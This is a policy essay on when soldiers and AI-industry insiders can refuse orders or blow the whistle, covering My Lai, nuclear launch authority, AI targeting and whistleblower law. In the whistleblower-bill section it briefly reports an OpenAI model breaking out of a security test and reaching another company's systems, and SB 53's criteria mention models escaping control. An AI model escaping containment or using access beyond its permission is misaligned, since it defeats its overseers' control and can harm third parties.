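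Without openly refusing an order, soldiers can ask for clarification, complain to an inspector general or interpret the order narrowly. The Orders Project suggests that an officer told to shoot protesters in the legs could instead tell subordinates to "demonstrate firmness within the limits of the law". Soldiers can also consult a military lawyer if there is time. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, saying they would be "roadblocks".

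### My Lai and the boat strike of 2025

In March 1968 American soldiers killed between 350 and 500 civilians in the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai. Lieutenant William Calley ordered his men to herd villagers into a ditch and shoot them. At his court-martial he said his company commander had told him to kill everyone there, which the commander denied. The court convicted Calley of 22 murders. Appeal judges held that even the least intelligent soldier would have known such an order was illegal. Calley was the only person convicted over the massacre, and he served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest.

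Several soldiers refused to shoot, and the Army did not punish them, but others did the killing. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air and landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers, and he got other helicopters to fly about a dozen people to safety. His angry reports by radio and in person led to an order to stop the killing. In 1970 the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee wanted to prosecute him. The Army gave him a medal for his actions 30 years after the killings.

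Thompson had advantages that Calley's men lacked. He was outside Calley's chain of command, he could see the whole scene, and he had an armed crew and a radio. A soldier who simply refuses to shoot saves people only if nobody else will shoot. Ford describes the same pattern in Iraq in 2008, when a sergeant ordered his men to execute four prisoners beside a canal. Some refused, but others killed the prisoners.

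The manual's example of firing on the shipwrecked arose in practice on 2 September 2025, when US forces destroyed a suspected smuggling boat in the Caribbean and then fired again, killing two survivors who were clinging to the wreckage. Maurer argues that nobody should have obeyed an order to kill those men, because they were clearly no threat. The Pentagon maintained that the second strike was lawful. No public record shows anyone in the chain of command refusing to carry it out. If nobody refused, even a textbook illegal order can be carried out when it comes from senior officers in the middle of an approved operation.

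### "You can refuse illegal orders"

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence services, posted a video to the troops. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, told them: "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." President Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

The Pentagon acted only against Kelly. He was the only one of the six who had retired from the military, so he draws a military pension and remains subject to military law. In January 2026 Hegseth formally censured him, began a process that could reduce his rank and pension, and warned that he might face prosecution if he kept making such statements. A grand jury refused to charge Kelly or Elissa Slotkin, another senator in the video, according to PBS's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon from punishing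 Sen. Kelly* (2026).

Kelly sued, and in February 2026 Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the punishment, finding that it was probably illegal retaliation for protected speech (*Kelly v. Hegseth*). The government had relied on cases that allow tighter limits on speech within the military. Leon replied that no court had ever applied those limits to a retired service member, let alone one who sits in Congress and helps oversee the armed forces.

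The government appealed, and the other five lawmakers filed a brief supporting Kelly (Goodlander, Crow and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for Amici Curiae*). At the hearing on 7 May, the judges argued over whether Kelly had ever urged troops to disobey lawful orders, and they seemed likely to split (Foretek, 2026, *Judges Clash On Whether Kelly Urged Order Disobedience*). Bloomberg Government judged that Kelly had the advantage (*Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*). The court does not seem to have ruled on the appeal since.

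Leon's reasoning gives little protection to people still in uniform. He accepted a 1974 precedent in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an Army captain who had encouraged soldiers at his base to refuse to fight in Vietnam. Kelly was describing the law, which is much easier to defend than telling soldiers to disobey a particular order, but an active-duty officer who made the same video would have far less protection than he did. Even people who had left the military were being careful. Leon cited a brief in which 41 retired officers reported that many veterans were staying out of public debate because they feared reprisals.

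### What service members say they would do

UMass Amherst (2025) reports that the university's Human Security Lab polled 818 active-duty US service members and found that 80% understood they may have a duty to refuse an order. Asked to say in their own words when they would disobey, just over 40% gave specific examples, according to Asia Times (2025). The most common was harming civilians, at 26%. Another 15% named other violations, such as torturing prisoners or harming US troops.

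These answers are encouraging about orders to commit massacres like My Lai, but much less so about orders that are less clearly wrong. Nearly 60% of respondents gave no specific example, and the examples others gave were mostly obvious atrocities. It is also much easier to say one would disobey than to do it. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

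Maurer cites a late-1970s survey of more than 700 US paratroopers. Those most committed to the military were the most willing to follow legal but immoral orders, although they rejected plainly illegal ones. If that is still true, a leader who gets a lawyer to approve a harmful plan removes the objection that matters most to career soldiers.

### How a nuclear launch order would travel

The president alone can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons, and neither advisers nor Congress have to agree. Advisers may give their opinion, but they must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Many details of the process are secret, but former officers and officials have described the main steps.

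1. The president decides. If enemy missiles were on their way, he would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning, review his options and choose, by the Congressional Research Service's account. He would normally hold a conference call with advisers such as the defence secretary and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. They would know more about his reasons than anyone else, and they could argue, stall or resign. But he doesn't have to consult them.

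2. The president proves who he is. He reads a code from a card to an officer at a military command centre, usually the one in the Pentagon. The officer could refuse to go on, and may have heard enough of the conference call to have good reason. The code itself confirms only that the speaker is the president. It is no evidence that the order is lawful or sensible.

3. The command centre sends the order. A small team turns the decision into a short coded message that identifies the war plan and the launch time and includes the codes that unlock the weapons. If this team refused, no crew would receive the message from them. The president could turn to another command centre, however. The network that supports him comprises perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and it has to keep working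 even during a nuclear attack. A network that can survive the loss of a command centre to a bomb can probably also survive the loss of one to an objector.

4. The crews check the message and launch. Two officers in an underground control centre compare the message with codes in a locked safe, enter the unlocking code and turn their keys together. Submarines and bombers have their own versions of this check. Either officer could refuse to turn a key. But they would know only that the message was genuine. They would not know why the president had sent it, and missile crews don't know what their missiles are aimed at.

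5. The missiles fly. Nobody can recall them.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, estimated that land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the president's order, and submarine missiles about ten minutes later.

The two-person rule mainly prevents a rogue officer from launching without an order. It does much less to stop a president. Blair explained that five crews share control of each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two of them can launch all 50. At least four crews would therefore have to refuse to stop the squadron from launching. If each crew independently had a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that at least four would refuse would be about 0.7%. If each had a 50% chance, it would still be only about 19%. These percentages are for stopping one squadron, and there are nine.

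A refusal would therefore have to come from the advisers or the command centre, where a few people know a lot and everyone further down the chain of command depends on them.

### Kehler's testimony and Hering's question

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on whether anyone could stop a nuclear launch. It was the first congressional hearing on launch authority since 1976, according to *Senate Examines Launch Authority* (Reif, 2017). Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, testified that the military must refuse an illegal launch order. He said a nuclear strike must meet the same legal tests as any other attack. It must be militarily necessary, distinguish between fighters and civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value.

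A senator asked whether the head of Strategic Command could refuse a president's order that failed those tests. Kehler said yes, but that it would lead to a "very difficult conversation" (PBS, *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused*). In such a case, he said, he would have told the president, "I'm not ready to proceed." Asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know (The Hill, *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky*, 2017). Another witness, the former Pentagon official Brian McKeon, said a president could replace a defence secretary or commander who resisted.

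The political scientist Peter Feaver, also a witness, distinguished between the military waking the president to report an attack and the president waking the military to demand one. In the second case, there would be no incoming missiles to justify the hurry and officers would want to know why he was asking, which makes refusal much more plausible. But military lawyers review the standard strike plans in advance, so even an unexpected order could refer to a plan that lawyers had already approved.

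In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to become a missile launch officer when he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course, and a board recommended his discharge. Hering argued that he needed to know whether he would be obeying a lawful order. The Air Force replied that a launch officer did not need to know this, and Hering's career ended in 1975.

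The Air Force's position has some logic, because nuclear deterrence depends on enemies believing that the crews will launch, and a crew underground has no good way to judge a president's reasons. But if the crews are supposed to trust that someone above them has checked the order, someone there has to be able to stop it, and Kehler's testimony suggests that nobody has worked out how.

### Four cases of restraint

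People often credit a few individuals with having prevented nuclear war. The evidence for each story is uneven.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, said decades later that the exhausted captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with them, helped calm him down. The torpedo, the charges and Arkhipov's presence are well established, but other Soviet submariners doubted that the captain came close to firing. There is little evidence of a formal vote, although popular accounts say that three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone voted against firing.

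In the summer of 1974, as Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. Schlesinger later confirmed that he had been worried about orders that bypassed him. Nobody has produced a written instruction, and accounts differ on whether he meant nuclear weapons or only the movement of troops. He had no legal power to veto a launch.

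On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellites signalled five incoming American missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more missiles and distrusting the new system. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the alarm. The alarm and Petrov's report are not in serious dispute, but it is much less certain that he prevented a war, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors would have looked for confirmation from radar.

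On 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went over the nuclear launch procedures with officers from the Pentagon's command centre. In *Peril* (2021), the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa write that Milley told the officers not to act on any order unless he was involved. Milley confirmed that he had reviewed the procedures but denied putting himself in the chain of command. In a memo to Congress he accepted that only the president can order a launch. There is no public evidence that Trump was considering a launch.

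None of the four refused a valid order to launch. Arkhipov, if Orlov is right, argued with his captain face to face. Petrov doubted a machine's warning. Schlesinger and Milley tried to make sure more people would be consulted before anyone acted. So these cases are weak evidence that a crew would defy a president. They are fairly good evidence that time and a second opinion help, though a launch under attack allows very little of either.

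### What kind of orders military AI involves

Soldiers are most likely to refuse an order when they can see that the act is a crime, as Thompson could. They are much less likely to refuse when they have only a few minutes to decide, know only their own part of the job and have good reason to assume that someone has checked that the order is legal. Most military AI tasks are done under these latter conditions.

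Suppose an army uses AI to choose targets. One person labels the images that train the model. An engineer sets how confident the model must be before it flags someone as a fighter. An analyst approves names from the list, and a pilot fires at coordinates. If the system flags 1,000 people and is wrong about 10% of them, it puts 100 innocent people on the list. But each name is 90% likely to be correct, so none of the 1,000 approvals looks like a crime.

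In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to flag suspected militants in Gaza, despite knowing that about one in ten was flagged in error. An intelligence officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts check targets independently. If the officer's account is accurate, he spent less time on each decision than a president would have in a missile attack, and he made such decisions all day.

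Military law gives such people little reason to refuse. Ford explains that if a commander reasonably judges that a target is worth the risk to civilians, subordinates have to carry out the strike even if they would have decided differently. Maurer's example is a drone operator told to fire on a boat of alleged smugglers. The order comes through the normal chain of command and concerns a military mission, and its legality depends on questions about treaties and presidential powers that an operator can't be expected to resolve. AI also makes many more decisions routine, and Maurer suspects, from his own experience, that soldiers question orders less when the task is routine.

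Operators could still recognize some illegal uses of military AI. An operator ordered to send armed drones against a peaceful crowd at home could see the crowd, and the order would be about as plainly illegal as those at My Lai. The illegality would be harder to recognize if she saw only a screen on which software had marked some of the people as armed. Like Petrov, she would have minutes to decide whether to trust the software, but she would have orders to shoot if she did.

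The commanders and lawyers who approve an AI system before anyone uses it have the best chance of objecting. They set its permitted error rate and its rules for firing, they have weeks to think, and they can see how the parts fit together. But there are few of them, and a defence secretary can replace them, as Hegseth did with the Army's and the Air Force's top lawyers.

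## What may insiders reveal, in companies and in government?

Hugh Thompson's reports from My Lai mattered because they reached someone who could order the killing to stop. An employee who refuses a task or resigns in protest also needs to tell someone why. Otherwise her employer loses one worker, and nobody outside learns anything they could act on.

Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic was too vague to give the company a specific accusation to answer. Jacob Coxon gave his reasons, and within days Anthropic's chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), though the company's own safety incidents may have influenced him more than Coxon did. But in government, if James Comey had resigned in 2004, he could not lawfully have told the public which programme he was resigning over.

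### Contracts and trade secrets

AI companies use two kinds of contract to keep staff quiet. A confidentiality agreement bars them from revealing the company's private information. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even if what they say is true and already public. Google put a lifetime non-disparagement clause in Sofia Liguori's contract. Staff who break either kind of agreement can be sued but not jailed.

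Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, such as a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the method used to train it. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime with a maximum of ten years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove that the accused meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, which people who disclose information as a safety warning rarely intend.

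The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or disclosures about dangers that no law forbids. Companies do have legitimate interests to protect, as OnLabor acknowledges. A detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help a rival or a criminal as well as a regulator.

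### OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned. OpenAI's exit papers put that stake at risk unless he signed a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and he refused, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

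The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published a document from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the company holding OpenAI's equity. Business Insider reported that the document contained broad clawback powers. Altman may have signed the document without reading those passages, but his signature makes it harder to excuse his not knowing about them.

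Some departing staff had only a week to sign or lose their equity, according to Gizmodo. Within about a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI began releasing most former employees from the agreements. Until then, the threat had worked without OpenAI having to carry it out, and the secrecy of the terms had kept employees from warning one another.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because "many of the risks we are concerned about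 are not yet regulated". According to LawAI, the dispute over the exit papers helped persuade members of Congress to propose a law.

### California's SB 53

California passed its own law first. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so by late January.

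The law bars these companies from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who report certain dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A safety tester almost certainly qualifies. A researcher like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, might not, and contractors do not.

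The danger also has to be catastrophic. SB 53 defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

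LawAI notes that this excludes cyberattacks, murders and thefts that a person directs the model to commit, whatever their scale. If a chief executive ordered a model to hack his critics, an employee could still report him under California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of any suspected violation of law. But neither that law nor SB 53 protects her if she reports a lawful use that is dangerous in some other way. SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it is little help to anyone worried about what the Pentagon does under "any lawful use" terms.

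A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The bill the Legislature passed exempts the report from public-records requests. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary with anonymised and combined details.

If the company punishes her, she has to show only that her report contributed to its decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This is the law's most useful feature, because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, so a lawsuit by the employee is the only serious deterrent.

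### Telling the wrong person

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak and two colleagues in October 2026 over allegations that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The company called the alleged disclosure a "breach of trust" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). One of the three believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

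If they did what OpenAI alleges, SB 53 would probably not have protected them, even if they meant to warn of a catastrophe, because a private organisation isn't one of the permitted recipients. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) objects to this feature of US law and argues that protection should depend on the warning, whoever receives it. The counter-argument is that an official has a duty to keep secrets and an outside group may not. But confidential reports don't inform the public. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

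New York's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of reports. It covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no threshold of 50 casualties. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to use a confidential portal, where they can report anonymously (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

### The EU's rules

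The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, along with relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation for a report. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. An employee may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, who normally have three months to tell her what they have done. If they fail to act, or if there is imminent danger, she may go public. No American law gives AI company staff a comparable right.

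The EU's whistleblower directive covers only breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the law's purpose. Ignoring a serious danger can be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". But the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive leaves the protection of classified information to national law.

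### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill also covers former employees and independent contractors, and that whistleblowers need only act in good faith. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

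Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with an OpenAI model that broke out of a security test in 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned the government would have had a strong case under the bill, but it is unclear whether current law would have protected her.

The bill still has gaps. It doesn't say whether taking back someone's equity counts as retaliation, even though the bill grew out of OpenAI's exit papers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, add that it might not protect outside evaluators hired to test models or employees who report violations of state law. Lawful mass surveillance would also be hard to bring under the bill, because it threatens people's liberty more obviously than their health or safety.

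The bill, S. 1792, is not yet law. The Senate referred it to committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no action since. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Lawmakers were still seeking changes to it in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the protections don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

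| | Who is protected | Whom they may tell | Lawful but dangerous conduct left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety-related employees of the largest developers; other staff only for reports of lawbreaking | State or federal officials, managers | Harm below the threshold, most human-directed misuse, lawful federal activity |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, some relatives | Company, authorities, sometimes the public | Anything EU law doesn't regulate, including military AI |
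| Federal bill (not in force) | Current and former employees, contractors | Federal officials, Congress, managers | Uses that threaten liberty rather than safety |

### Government work without secrets

Most federal employees may tell almost anyone, including a reporter, about lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger, unless a statute forbids it or the information is classified. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a journalist that his agency planned to save money by taking marshals off some flights during a hijacking alert. The agency fired him, but he won in the Supreme Court in 2015 because only a regulation, not a statute, barred the disclosure.

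Formally, an ordinary civil servant may speak more freely than an OpenAI engineer, but she could still lose her job and spend years getting it back. Santiago (2026) describes a worker at the Department of Veterans Affairs whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. The department approved his blog post about it and then let him go. Its attempt to block his case failed in September 2026.

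### A promise for life

This freedom doesn't extend to classified information. Before seeing any, an employee or contractor signs Standard Form 312, a contract not to disclose it to anyone unauthorised. The duty continues after she leaves the job and lasts for life unless the government releases her in writing. The form also entitles the government to any money she earns from a breach. It now states that it doesn't override the whistleblower laws, but those laws let her disclose classified information only to people cleared to receive it.

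People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a further agreement to submit their writing for review before publication. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still gave the government all his profits from the book, because he had broken his agreement. Someone who resigned from a secret AI project could therefore need her former agency's permission to publish even a careful essay about why.

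### Losing a clearance

The government can also take away her clearance, which usually ends her job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, and then dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that the appeals board for federal employees could check only whether the Navy had followed the proper steps, not whether the refusal was justified. Courts will hear some constitutional claims, but they almost never second-guess the judgement that someone is a security risk.

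Since 2012 the government's rules have forbidden agencies to withdraw a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, and Congress put that into law in 2014. A whistleblower who loses her clearance can eventually appeal to a panel of three inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend that the agency restore it. Meanwhile she can't do classified work for the agency or any contractor. That may rule out most of the jobs a specialist in military AI knows how to do.

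### The Espionage Act

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give an unauthorised person information "relating to the national defense" that could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Giving secrets to a foreign government can bring a life sentence, or death in some cases.

Judges don't let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public. A presidential order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, but the order doesn't make it legal to leak such information. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents about US drone strikes. They showed that in one five-month period in Afghanistan, nearly 90% of the people killed were not the intended targets. Hale pleaded guilty and received a 45-month prison sentence in 2021.

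The case for such a strict rule is that a single employee knows only some of the facts and can't undo a mistaken disclosure. A document that exposes an abuse may also reveal an informant. But a judge could consider that risk when weighing a public-interest defence, whereas under present law the jury never hears why the defendant disclosed the information.

### Katharine Gun

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 also makes no exception for good motives, but its maximum sentence is lower, at two years in prison. Present and former members of the intelligence services commit an offence by revealing anything about their work without authority, whether or not the disclosure does damage. The House of Lords confirmed in 2002 that they can't use the public interest as a defence.

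Katharine Gun was a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ. In January 2003 she received an email in which an NSA official asked for help spying on UN Security Council members whose votes could decide whether the council backed an invasion of Iraq. She passed it to a friend, and *The Observer* published it on 2 March. Gun soon confessed to her managers, lost her job and faced prosecution.

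Her lawyers planned to argue that she had acted out of necessity, to prevent deaths in an illegal war, and they asked for the government's legal advice on the invasion. In February 2004 the prosecution offered no evidence and the case collapsed. The then director of public prosecutions later said that a fair trial would have required disclosures that would have endangered national security.

The invasion went ahead 18 days after the article. Britain and the United States gave up on a second UN resolution, but France had threatened to veto it, so it is hard to credit Gun's leak with that. Her freedom is also a poor guide to what would happen to other leakers, since it depended on the government having more to lose from the trial than she did.

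### Inspectors general and Congress

An inspector general investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. Under a 1998 law, intelligence employees and contractors who want to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't forward it to the agency's head, the employee or contractor may contact the committees directly, but only after telling the agency and following its security instructions.

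An urgent concern includes a serious violation of law but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An analyst who thinks a lawful AI targeting system is reckless could have her complaint dismissed on that ground. The 1998 law also didn't protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Later rules added some protection for intelligence employees, and Congress extended it to contractors in 2018, but the executive branch enforces these protections and whistleblowers generally can't sue.

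The channel has worked at least once for a complaint about a president. On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Congress learned that the complaint existed only because the inspector general told its intelligence committees. The public read it 45 days after the officer filed it, and the House impeached Trump that December. Trump fired the inspector general the following April, and in January 2025 he fired about 17 other inspectors general.

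Other complaints have taken longer. One about Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, reached congressional leaders in early 2026, after about eight months. The recipients may also be nearly as constrained as the whistleblower. After a briefing on President Bush's surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent the vice president a handwritten letter saying he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers, which the secrecy rules forbade. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the programme continued.

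### Thomas Drake and Edward Snowden

Thomas Drake, a senior official at the NSA, thought the agency was wasting more than $1 billion on a data-analysis system called Trailblazer. He said the NSA had rejected a cheaper system, ThinThread, that protected Americans' privacy better, and he also believed that warrantless surveillance was illegal. From 2001 he raised these concerns with his superiors, the agency's lawyers, its inspector general and congressional investigators. In 2002 he became a main source for a complaint that former colleagues made to the Pentagon's inspector general. The inspector general's report in December 2004 largely supported their criticism of Trailblazer, but it was classified, and the NSA didn't cancel the system until 2006.

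Drake then began talking to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter, and says he gave her nothing classified. The FBI searched his home in 2007. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten crimes, five of them under the Espionage Act, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. Days before trial, they dropped those charges and he pleaded guilty to misusing a government computer, a minor offence. He served no time, but by then he had lost his career and taken a job in an Apple store.

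In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a huge collection of classified documents, including a court order that let the NSA collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. He fled to Hong Kong and then Russia, which has since made him a citizen. He still faces charges under the Espionage Act.

Snowden's defenders argue that the lawful channels could not have worked. Judges on the secret surveillance court had approved the telephone programme and the intelligence committees knew about it, so the people he was supposed to tell had already accepted it. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. The protections for intelligence employees did not clearly cover contractors like Snowden. Publication, by contrast, led to the end of the bulk collection two years later.

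Snowden's critics reply that he never seriously tried official channels. The NSA found only one relevant email from him, a question about which laws outrank others, although Snowden says he also raised concerns with colleagues. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that most of what he took concerned military and intelligence programmes of value to foreign adversaries and had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Critics also point out that prosecutors charged Drake over documents and his dealings with the press, not over his complaints to Congress.

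The argument for publishing the telephone order Snowden leaked is strong, because the officials who could have stopped the programme had been told about it and had let it continue. That argument doesn't extend to everything else he took. Drake's experience shows that an inspector general can confirm a complaint without the public finding out, and it gives future insiders good reason to doubt that official channels will protect them.

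### One researcher in two settings

Suppose a researcher discovers that her leaders are using an AI model to break into the email accounts of opposition politicians and compile files on them. This is plainly illegal, and she has logs that prove it.

If she works for a private company in California and none of the work is classified, she can call the FBI or the state's attorney general that afternoon without telling her manager first. She can also show the logs to any lawyer in confidence. SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk don't cover her report, since people are directing the model, but the state's general whistleblower law protects her because she is reporting a crime. If her evidence is good, investigators could ask a judge for a search warrant within days. The company may still fire her, and she would then have to sue. If she goes to a newspaper instead, the hacked politicians could read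 about it the next morning. She would have less legal protection and might face an expensive lawsuit, but prosecutors would be unlikely to charge her with a crime.

Suppose she works on the same system inside an intelligence agency, where the programme is classified. She can tell a cleared superior or an inspector general, but not her family, an uncleared lawyer or the politicians themselves. The intelligence committees receive her complaint after 21 days if everyone keeps to the deadlines, but it could take months if the head of the agency is part of the scheme. The committees could question officials in private or try to cut off funding, but their members also have to keep the secret. Meanwhile, the agency might suspend her clearance on a pretext. A newspaper could publish her logs just as quickly as in the company case, but she could go to prison for up to ten years on each count, and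 the jury would not hear that the programme was illegal.

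## How would classifying frontier AI work change employees' freedom to object?

Staff at private AI companies can report wrongdoing more freely than intelligence staff can, mainly because the companies' work isn't classified. The US government has several ways to make such work secret, but most require the company's cooperation. Under current law, officials can't simply declare a company's own training methods secret.

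### How private work becomes secret

The ordinary rules for classifying information come from *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors the classification system, confirms in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that the order still applies. An official may classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. A model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers normally fails the first requirement, however dangerous it is.

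A government contract can make some of an AI company's work classified. The company first needs a facility clearance, which an agency or an existing contractor has to sponsor, and its senior managers need clearances of their own. If the Pentagon then pays the company to retrain a model on secret intelligence reports, the government can classify the new weights and any methods the company develops for the job. The original model stays unclassified.

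The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers some inventions that the government neither owns nor paid for. When someone applies for a patent, a defence agency can have the Patent Office order the applicant to keep the invention secret, for a year at a time. An applicant who breaks the order can be imprisoned for two years. AI companies can mostly avoid this law by keeping their training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

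Nuclear law goes much further. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone works it out, even a private citizen using public sources. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article. About six months later a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

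Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well violate the Atomic Energy Act, even if it pieced them together from public sources. The Act might therefore cover the weights of a model that had learned to design nuclear weapons, but it doesn't cover AI research in general.

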